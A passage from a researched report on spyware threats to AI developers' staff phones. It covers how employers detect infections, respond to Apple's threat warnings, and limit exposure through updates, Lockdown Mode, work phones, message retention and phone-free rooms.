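The value can also be measured in money. A method that halves the computing power needed for a training run saves a developer half the computing cost of that run, and may save as much again on the next one. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud who now invests in security companies, told the Wall Street Journal that the cost of training makes AI companies' intellectual property more valuable. That cost also limits how many thieves can use the intellectual property they steal.

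OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they go public, according to Mint. These valuations don't measure what the companies' secrets are worth, because investors are also paying for customers, staff and computers, which a spy can't copy from a phone.

The largest gains from a stolen method would probably go to a developer, or a state-backed programme, that has good engineers and plenty of computing power but is still some way behind the leaders. The strongest rivals could probably use the method fastest, but they are also the most likely to find it themselves. It could save a weak rival years of research, but that rival may lack the skill or computing power to use it.

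## How would the organization find out, and what must it then do?

An employer may discover an infected phone through its own network records, a forensic examination or a warning from the phone's maker. All of these miss some infections, and a warning can arrive months after the attack. The employer therefore often has to act before it knows whether anyone broke into the phone.

### Why an employer sees so little

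Security software on a work laptop usually has deep access to the operating system and can monitor programs as they start. Phone makers don't give other companies that access. A security app on an iPhone runs in a sandbox like any other app, so it can't monitor the kernel. Access Now, a digital rights organization that runs a helpline for activists and journalists, warns that such apps may fail to inspect the parts of the phone where spyware runs. A clean result means only that the app didn't find the few signs it checks for. Access Now adds that the leading spyware vendors test their products against popular detection tools before selling them.

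Operators also remove evidence. The attackers behind Operation Triangulation deleted crash logs and traces of the message that delivered the exploit. Kaspersky found an unused function called "PSPDetect" in one of the attackers' screening programs, which could check whether particular files existed on a device. Kaspersky thinks "PSP" may stand for "personal security product". The attackers had evidently thought about security software, although the list of files was empty in the copies Kaspersky analysed and they may have intended the function for Macs.

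If the phone belongs to the employee, the employer may have no software on it and usually needs the employee's consent to examine it. An implant on that phone can still record the same meetings as one on a work phone.

### Unusual traffic on the office network

Kaspersky noticed Triangulation because of odd traffic on an office Wi-Fi network that served only mobile devices. The network can record which servers a phone contacted, when, and how much data it sent, and an implant on the phone can't delete those records. Checking them covers every phone on the network at once and can reveal spyware that nobody has seen before.

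The main weakness of monitoring the employer's network is that it misses anything an implant uploads from the phone owner's home or over a mobile connection. The employer could route its phones' traffic through its own network wherever they are, but an implant that controls the kernel may be able to bypass that routing, and few people would accept it on a private phone.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company monitors 2,000 phones with a rule that wrongly flags each phone once in 1,000 days. The security team gets two false alarms a day, which it can probably handle. If the rule wrongly flags each phone once in 100 days, the team gets 20 a day and may stop investigating them properly. Kaspersky's phone-only network probably made strange traffic easier to spot, but the oldest traces there were more than three years old when they were found.

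### Backups, system logs and crash reports

A forensic examiner copies a backup of the phone and its system logs, then searches them for signs of known spyware, such as the names of its processes or the accounts that sent the exploit. This search can confirm and date an infection, as it did for the Serbian student.

Old backups can be especially useful, because an implant can't delete traces from a copy on the owner's computer. In the Triangulation case, Kaspersky found 36 of the attackers' Apple IDs in their clean-up program and published them, so anyone with an old backup can now search it for those IDs.

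An examiner mostly finds what resembles earlier cases, and the evidence doesn't last. Access Now says that a phone overwrites data every minute it stays on. It also says that good investigators rarely guarantee that someone is safe. A simple formula shows how much a clean result is worth. If *p* is the chance of infection before the examination and *d* is the chance that the examiner would detect an infection:

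chance of infection after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 50% and *d* is 60%, a clean result lowers the chance of infection only to about 29%. Both inputs are assumptions, but an employer that gave the phone back after this result would be taking a considerable risk.

Crash reports can reveal attacks that use unknown flaws, since a failed exploit often crashes the program it attacks. But an exploit that works smoothly may cause no crash, and ordinary bugs crash programs too. iVerify's dispute with Apple shows how hard it is to tell an attack from a bug without a copy of the exploit.

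### Android's intrusion logging

Logs are much more useful if the phone copies them elsewhere before an implant can delete them. In May 2025 Google announced an Android feature that does this, called intrusion logging, and said it would arrive later that year. It is part of Advanced Protection, a set of stricter security settings. The phone backs up its logs in encrypted form, and only the owner can open them. An implant that later takes over the phone shouldn't be able to erase the logs already backed up.

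Not every Android phone offers the feature, so an employer should check each model it issues. The owner has to turn the feature on before the attack and must also share the logs with the employer. An implant that controls the kernel may be able to stop or falsify later entries. On phones that it fully manages, an employer can separately collect Android's security and network logs, but an implant could interfere with those too.

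### What an Apple warning means

Apple's threat notifications work on private phones as well as managed ones. Apple calls them "high-confidence alerts" that someone has individually targeted the user with mercenary spyware, but acknowledges that its investigations can never be certain. It doesn't name the attacker, and it won't explain what prompted a warning because attackers could use that information to avoid detection.

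A warning also doesn't mean the attack succeeded. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) explains that a warning means Apple believes someone tried to compromise the device, and that only forensic analysis can confirm whether they succeeded. Such analyses have confirmed infections in many cases. The absence of a warning proves little, since Apple can warn people only about attacks it detects.

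Scammers can imitate these warnings. A genuine one never asks the recipient to click a link, install anything or give a password. The recipient can check it by signing in to their Apple Account on Apple's website, preferably from another device. Google sends warnings too. TechRepublic's *Apple and Google Alert Users Worldwide After New Spyware Activity Surfaces* describes a round of warnings to several hundred accounts about Intellexa, the maker of Predator.

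### The rounds of August and October 2026

On 13 August 2026 Apple sent spyware warnings to people in 110 countries, a figure it confirmed to TechCrunch, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple sends fresh wave of mercenary spyware warnings worldwide*. In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), John Scott-Railton called the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the warnings "pretty unprecedented". The next round began on 29 October and covered 99 countries. Gulf News' *Apple warns iPhone users in 99 countries over spyware attacks* attributes that figure to the notification that the Lebanese journalist Radwan Mortada received and made public.

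Apple doesn't publish how many people it warns, so the drop from 110 countries to 99 doesn't show that attacks became rarer. The total number of countries since 2021 doesn't measure how common attacks are either, because new attacks in countries already counted don't change it. Apple gave that total as more than 150 in December 2025 and still does.

Access Now says warnings often concern attempts made some months earlier. Citizen Lab dated the Serbian student's infection to December 2025 or January 2026, and Dagens PS's *Spionvarning i 99 länder* connects its discovery to the August warnings. If that connection is right, the warning came six to eight months after the infection, although it may have concerned a later attempt.

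Apple sends its warnings in rounds, which may add to the delay. CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, announced an earlier round on 26 February 2026. If Apple sent no others before August, someone whose phone was attacked in early March would have waited more than five months for a warning.

### What Germany told its politicians

Members of the German parliament (the Bundestag) and federal government received warnings in the October round. Business Today reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised recipients over the following weekend to "assume that their device may have been compromised".

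In early November the government had not confirmed a single infection or disclosed how many officials had received warnings, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries*. The digital ministry stressed that a warning does not in itself prove an intrusion. The summary of ZDFheute's *Hackerangriff mit Spyware* states that Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger confirmed a report of infected phones, but Dagens PS quotes him telling the broadcaster ARD that people could so far only speculate about what had happened. He most likely confirmed the warnings rather than the infections.

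The Free Press Journal's *Germany Politicians Warned Of iPhone Hack After Apple Spyware Alerts* cites a Financial Times report that the attackers used a zero-click flaw and needed only their targets' phone numbers. Security officials thought a state was almost certainly behind the attack, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker or the spyware.

The BSI's advice makes sense even if most of the phones turn out to be clean. Suppose replacing a phone and its owner's passwords costs an employer $5,000 in equipment and staff time, and leaving an infected phone in use would cost it another $1 million. Replacing them is then worthwhile if the chance of infection is above 0.5%, and after a warning from Apple the chance is probably far higher.

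The Bundestag's administration also acted without waiting for proof. Members choose their own phones, but the administration decides which devices may connect to its network. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Bundestag*, the administration told members to update immediately and, when some didn't, temporarily blocked what Vice-President Andrea Lindholz called a considerable number of devices. Lindholz has suggested that members might in future get official phones with limited functions, as ministers do.

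### Preserve the evidence first

Updating a phone is good advice unless the phone may already have an implant, because updating restarts it. In 2025 CERT-FR asked people who had received a warning to keep Apple's original email and not to alter the phone in any way, even by restarting it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France Warns Apple Users of New Spyware Campaign*. Access Now instead recommends updating the phone, turning on Lockdown Mode (an optional high-security setting) and making a backup. This suits people who may wait some time for an examiner and need protection meanwhile. An employer that can get an examiner to the phone within hours should follow the French advice.

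Until then, the phone may still be recording. Airplane mode doesn't stop spyware from working, according to *Hygiène numérique des téléphones mobiles* (2025), a guide from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The employee should leave the phone charging in an empty room and contact the security team from another device. If no examiner can come for several days, the employer should have someone make a backup and then switch the phone off. Keeping it on to preserve evidence isn't worth the risk of another week of recorded meetings, since the phone is gradually overwriting that evidence anyway.

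The employer needs to choose an examiner in advance. Apple refers recipients of its threat notifications to Access Now's helpline, but the helpline can assist only members of civil society, which excludes most employees of an AI developer. Citizen Lab generally has the same restriction and keeps no list of experts to whom it can refer others.

### Replace the phone and everything it could sign in to

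Once the examiner has copied the evidence, the employee needs a new phone. Citizen Lab's *Steps to Be Safer After a Possible Targeting*, written for people warned about their WhatsApp accounts, recommends replacement because the researchers don't know whether the spyware involved can survive a factory reset on every phone. The employer should keep the old phone switched off in a safe place and not wipe it, since a reset would probably destroy evidence an expert might need later.

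The next step is to end all the employee's sessions, because some tokens keep working after the implant is gone. An administrator can do this without touching the phone, through central sign-in and then in any app that issues its own tokens. If someone already appears to be using the employee's account, the administrator should end the sessions immediately, even if the examiner hasn't finished and the operator might notice.

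The employee then uses the new phone or another clean device to change passwords and replace the secrets behind app-generated codes, because an implant on the old phone could copy the new ones. In a 2025 warning reproduced in PhoneArena's *Apple sends a serious warning to iPhone users in 100 countries*, Apple tells people who can't reach an expert to change the passwords for any sensitive service they have used on the phone. Email should come first, because other services send password resets there. An operator with an old password might sign in again before the employee changes it, so the administrator should end all sessions a second time once the passwords are changed.

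Restoring the old phone's backup can bring back saved passwords and the secrets that generate login codes. That does no harm if the employee has already replaced them, but one forgotten account could leave the operator with access.

### Review months of sign-ins

The security team then looks for anything the operator did with the employee's access. It should check for unfamiliar devices, large downloads, new mail-forwarding rules, newly added approval devices and help desk requests. A stolen token can make an intruder look like the employee, so the team also has to compare the records with the employee's real movements. For example, session activity during the employee's ten-hour flight without internet access needs an explanation.

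The review has to go back to the start of the possible infection. If a warning arrives on 13 August about a phone infected in December, an employer that keeps sign-in records for 90 days can look back only to 15 May. It would have no records from the first five months, when the attacker may have done the most damage. Keeping these records for at least a year would cover a delay like the Serbian one.

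The employer should also consider whether the employee's colleagues were targeted, since an operator interested in one member of a research team may well have tried the others. Citizen Lab recommends that people who receive Apple's warnings ask close contacts, including family and collaborators, to have their phones checked.

### Work out what the operator heard and read

The backup shows which messages and files were on the phone at the end. Establishing what people said near it is much harder, and the security team has to use calendars, travel records and the employee's memory. Three meetings a day add up to about 130 in two months, not counting conversations in corridors. The team can exclude meetings where the phone was in another room and start with the most sensitive of the rest.

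Network records can show how much data the phone sent from the office, but it may have sent far more from the owner's home.

The employer can't cancel an overheard conversation as it can a password, and it usually can't find out who has listened to the recording or received a summary. It can only limit the consequences, for example by changing a negotiating position or telling a business partner that someone may have overheard a confidential meeting. It should also tell colleagues who discussed an illness or a job offer on that phone, because they may need to protect themselves.

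### Why an employee might keep a warning quiet

Apple sends its warning to the phone's owner, so the employer may not learn of it unless the owner reports it. Scott-Railton said that for every notification people mention publicly, there is "a huge notification iceberg that the public will never learn about".

An employee has understandable reasons to say nothing. Handing over a private phone can expose medical messages, family photos or a conversation with a recruiter. The employee may also fear losing access to interesting work, or getting into trouble because colleagues discussed research in a private chat.

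The employer can address these worries before anyone receives a warning. It can pay an outside examiner and agree in writing that it will receive only the technical findings, such as whether the examiner found spyware and when it was active. Access Now says investigators should expose as little as possible of a person's photos, contacts and communications when they collect data. The employer can also provide a new phone the same day, promise not to punish anyone for what a report reveals about their phone habits, and restore normal access as soon as the employee has clean devices.

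Even fairly willing employees won't report every warning. If five employees receive warnings and each has a 60% chance of reporting theirs, independently of the others, the company has a 99% chance of hearing from at least one of them but only about an 8% chance of hearing from all five. After the first report, it should therefore tell the rest of the team that warnings are arriving and offer everyone the same examination, including people who haven't reported a warning.

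## Which phone measures reduce the yield?

Software updates, Lockdown Mode and memory protection make employees' phones harder to infect, but they do little to limit an implant that gets in anyway. To reduce the data and conversations an implant can capture, an employer needs rules about what staff keep on their phones and where they take them.

### Prompt updates

Attackers keep using flaws long after the phone's maker has fixed them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that attacked iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 through web pages their users visited. In February 2025, a surveillance vendor's customer was using it to exploit a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year profit-seeking attackers in China had put it on many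 fake financial sites. Two of the exploits relied on flaws already known from Operation Triangulation.

The kit didn't work on the latest version of iOS. Updating takes a restart and a few minutes, so it is the easiest protection available. The employer may also have to replace some older phones, because old models can get their fixes late. On 28 September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in the iPhone's graphics software that someone may already have exploited against "specific targeted individuals", according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). Owners of the iPhone XS and XR, released in 2018, had to wait another four weeks, so an employee with one of these phones could have been exposed for most of October even after installing every update on the day it appeared.

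### Memory protection on recent iPhones

Many exploits make a program read or write memory that belongs to something else. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement labels blocks of memory with secret tags, and the chip allows a program access only with the matching tag. If the tags don't match, the phone can stop the program and log the event. Apple says the protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes and barely affects performance. It also says the protection is always on, so the owner only has to buy a recent phone. Other companies' apps get the tagging only if their developers adopt it, so an employer could reasonably ask whether the developer of its chat app has done so.

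Apple's evidence came from its own attempts to rebuild earlier exploit chains. Calif, a California security company, has since got past the same protection on a Mac with a kernel exploit. Its researchers found the flaws on 25 April 2026 and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. The exploit needed a program already running on the Mac, so it was only one part of what a remote attacker would need.

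In October, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris. iTnews reports that the jailbreak survived a restart. No iPhone implant analysed since 2021 is known to have done so unaided. A week later, Calif jailbroke another new model, the iPhone Duo, through Signal and iMessage. One of the researchers said Apple's next update fixed most of the flaws.

Calif hasn't published the technical details, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the attack was or how much work it took. It also hasn't linked its work to any spyware vendor. Calif sells security expertise, so it benefits from impressive demonstrations. Even so, the demonstrations show that a small expert team can beat the protection. The protection is still worth having, because attackers with older or cheaper tools may not get past it.

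### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode turns off features that spyware often exploits. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, it blocks most Messages attachments, apart from certain images, videos and audio, and disables link previews. It also blocks some complex web technologies and FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days. A stranger therefore has fewer ways to send data that the phone will process automatically.

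With this protection on, some websites load slowly or lose their images, and shared photo albums disappear from the phone. Ordinary calls and plain text messages still work. The owner can exempt trusted websites and apps, and Engadget's *iPhone Lockdown Mode* says the owner can also exempt chosen contacts, but each exemption reduces the protection.

Employers cannot enrol a phone in device management while Lockdown Mode is on, so they should enrol it first and switch on Lockdown Mode afterwards. The phone then stays managed, and administrators can still change its settings.

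Lockdown Mode has a very good record against real spyware. In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device that had it turned on. The headline of MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) is broader than Apple's statement, which covers only mercenary spyware attacks that Apple knows of. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, said his team hadn't seen a successful attack of this kind either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*.

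Engadget reports that researchers found that phones in Lockdown Mode were immune to a 2023 exploit that installed Pegasus through iMessage. The Coruna kit stopped its attack without infecting the phone when it detected Lockdown Mode. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't explain why. The exploits may have needed a web feature that Lockdown Mode disables, or the developers may have wanted to avoid cautious users who might report them.

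This record covers only detected attacks, and Apple doesn't publish how many people use the setting. But people who use it are probably more likely to be targeted than the average iPhone owner, so a long run without a known failure is stronger evidence that it works than it would be for a random group.

In November 2026 Calif released a video of a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. According to BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, the user first had to accept a malicious PDF sent through AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between nearby devices. The attack was therefore not zero-click, and an operator in another country couldn't easily have copied it. Calif may have chosen AirDrop because Lockdown Mode blocks most attachments in Messages, but it hasn't said so.

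More worrying for an employer, the phone stayed jailbroken after an update to iOS 27.2, according to Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video*. If spyware could also survive an update, installing one wouldn't clean an infected phone, which is another reason to replace the phone after a confirmed attack.

### Android's Advanced Protection

Android's closest equivalent is Advanced Protection, which turns on a group of settings and stops anyone from turning them off individually. According to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*, the phone refuses apps from unknown sources, limits USB access while locked, turns off some Chrome features that attackers could exploit, and uses memory tagging in apps that support it.

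Several of these settings protect against someone who has the phone in hand. Blocking outside apps would hinder an attacker trying to install a program like NoviSpy, which has to be installed manually, but not one who also had the PIN needed to switch Advanced Protection off. The phone also restarts if it stays locked for 72 hours, which protects a lost or confiscated phone but wouldn't interrupt an implant on a phone that its owner unlocks every day.

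Google warns that memory tagging may slow the phone down. Owners also lose apps from outside approved sources, and may have no mobile service where only old 2G networks exist. Apple argues that its own memory protection is stronger, citing published research in which tagging was bypassed on Google's Pixel phones. Apple competes with Google, but others can check that research.

There is much less public evidence on Advanced Protection than on Lockdown Mode. Neither Google's description nor Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) cites a spyware attack that Advanced Protection stopped. Amnesty International, which helped Google design the feature, said in May 2026 that it required Android 16 and was available only on Pixel phones, with other makers expected to follow.

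That month Google also launched the intrusion logging it had promised a year earlier. By default, the phone uploads its logs once a day, so an implant might interfere with entries recorded since the last upload. The logs can include browsing history, so an employee may be reluctant to share them with an employer.

### Making an infected phone worth less

The next four measures assume that an attack has succeeded. Each one reduces a different part of what the operator can collect.

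| Measure | Stored data | Live recording | Sign-in secrets | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work phone | Keeps work files off the private phone, and private files off the work phone | No reduction | Keeps work secrets off the private phone | Everything on the phone that the attacker infects |
| No company accounts on private phones | Removes most work messages and files | No reduction | Removes work passwords and tokens, unless a personal account has saved them | Private chats with colleagues, photos, speech and location |
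| Short message retention | Removes older messages | No reduction | Removes old passwords pasted into chats | Recent messages, and new ones while the implant runs |
| Phone-free rooms | Prevents photos of whiteboards and screens | Prevents recording in those rooms | No reduction | Everything already on the phone, and speech elsewhere |

A separate work phone makes some of the other measures easier to accept. An employee can leave Lockdown Mode on permanently if relatives send their videos to a different phone. The employee can also keep the work number off business cards and public profiles, which makes it harder for an attacker to find. But colleagues will save the number, and an implant on any of their phones can copy it. If the employee takes both phones into a meeting, an implant on either one can record it.

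Banning company accounts from private phones works better if the employer supplies a work phone, so that staff don't turn to private chats. The ban also has to cover work passwords saved in personal cloud accounts, like the one involved in the Okta breach.

Message retention is easy to quantify. If the app deletes messages after a fixed period:

days of messages exposed = retention period + days the implant runs

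Short message retention helps most against a brief infection. Suppose a team chat goes back three years. An implant that runs for one day exposes 1,096 days of messages, but deleting messages after 30 days cuts that to 31. If the implant runs for 60 days, the same limit cuts the exposure from 1,155 days to 90.

The company may need old messages for legal reasons, and researchers may need them to check why they made a decision. The company can keep these messages in an archive that only managed laptops can open. Without an archive, people will copy useful messages into their own notes, where no deletion rule applies.

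Of the four measures, only phone-free rooms stop a phone from recording a meeting. Suppose 12 people attend and each phone has a 1% chance of being infected. If everyone brings a phone, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. If only one person ignores the rule, the chance is 1%. Imperfect compliance is therefore much better than none, unless the person who ignores the rule is a senior executive whose phone is far more likely to be infected than the others.

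The employer has to put the phone lockers out of earshot and decide what to do about watches and laptops, which also have microphones. Staff need another way to receive urgent calls. Even then, a phone ban does nothing about a recorder hidden in the room.

### How much attention do phones deserve?

iVerify's Rocky Cole told the Associated Press in 2025 that "no one is watching the phones". People who share his view argue that a company with closely monitored laptops and servers has left an obvious gap. iVerify and Lookout both sell products to fill it, so their warnings need support from people who don't.

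Some of that support exists. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, which doesn't sell phone security, called the public response to Apple's August warnings "a clear indication that something bigger is going on". The infections at Kaspersky, which specializes in finding malware, are further evidence. The Associated Press reports that Chinese hackers sought access to phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign.

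The same article describes a Chinese campaign that let hackers listen to Americans' calls and read their texts. It went through telephone companies, so a stricter handset policy would have done little against it. End-to-end encrypted calls and messages would have helped more.

Attacks are also becoming cheaper. According to the Atlantic Council opinion piece, Google reported in May 2026 the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. Coruna's spread to criminals is another reason to expect more attacks on phones, but it mainly supports updating them promptly. It gives an employer little reason to ban phones from meetings if every phone in the room has current software.

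People who consider phones a lower priority point out that Apple expects the vast majority of users never to face mercenary spyware. Apple has an interest in saying so, but the high price of exploit chains also suggests that few people are targeted. Attackers also have cheaper options. Retool's intruder used text messages and a phone call, and the engineer convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets already worked there. Replacing passwords with hardware security keys is probably a better first use of an employer's money than buying everyone a second phone.

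Strict rules can also backfire if people work around them. The Associated Press reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had an internet connection in his office that bypassed the Pentagon's security protocols so he could use Signal on a personal computer. Hegseth denies sharing classified information on Signal. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, accidentally added a magazine editor to a Signal chat about military plans, which exposed the discussion without any spyware.

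Michael Williams of Syracuse University told the Associated Press that these officials all had access to secure communications platforms. An approved tool may therefore need to be almost as convenient as the one it replaces. But two cabinet-level officials are weak evidence about ordinary employees, since few engineers could get their own unmonitored connection installed at work.

The two sides disagree less if the employer applies different rules to different people. Suppose a second phone costs $1,500 per person a year, including lost time. Giving one to all 2,000 employees would cost $3 million a year, while giving one to the 100 people with the most sensitive knowledge would cost $150,000. Prompt updates are cheap enough to require of everyone who connects a phone to company systems, and the stricter measures make sense for a small group even if attacks are rare.

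### What different roles need

| Role | Main yield from an infected phone | Most useful measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Plans, negotiations, contacts and movements | Recent work phone in Lockdown Mode; phone-free rooms for sensitive meetings; short retention | Location, and talk in cars, hotels and restaurants |
| Security engineer | Security arrangements, alerts and sign-in secrets | Separate work phone; approvals and administration only from a managed laptop | Conversations about incidents, and who is on call |
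| Researcher | Methods and results in speech, chats and photos | Phone-free rooms for research meetings; short retention; no research chats on private phones | Talk at lunch, and private chats that break the rules |
| Other staff | Work mail, contacts and any group chats they belong to | Prompt updates; a managed phone, or no company accounts on a private one | Recent mail on a managed phone, and nearby speech |

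Executives are the most obvious targets and the hardest people to restrict. They receive documents from outsiders and often work from a phone while travelling. Their assistants need the same protection, because an assistant's phone may hold the executive's calendar, travel bookings and mail.

Phone-free rooms suit on-call security engineers badly because they can't leave their phones in a locker for three hours. Blocking approvals and system changes from their phones matters more. A team investigating an infected phone should still discuss the case in person with all phones elsewhere, since the implant's operator may have infected an investigator's phone too.

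Sign-in rules protect researchers less than they protect security engineers, because a researcher can give away a training method just by talking about it near a compromised phone. A company could require phone-free rooms only for meetings about unpublished methods. It should also provide a quick way to photograph a whiteboard without a phone, such as a fixed camera that saves the picture to the company's servers.

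For most other staff, banning phones would cause more trouble than it prevents. But job titles can be a poor guide to who needs protection. A recruiter in the research leaders' group chat has the same messages on their phone as the leaders do, so the employer should either give them the same protection or remove them from the chat.
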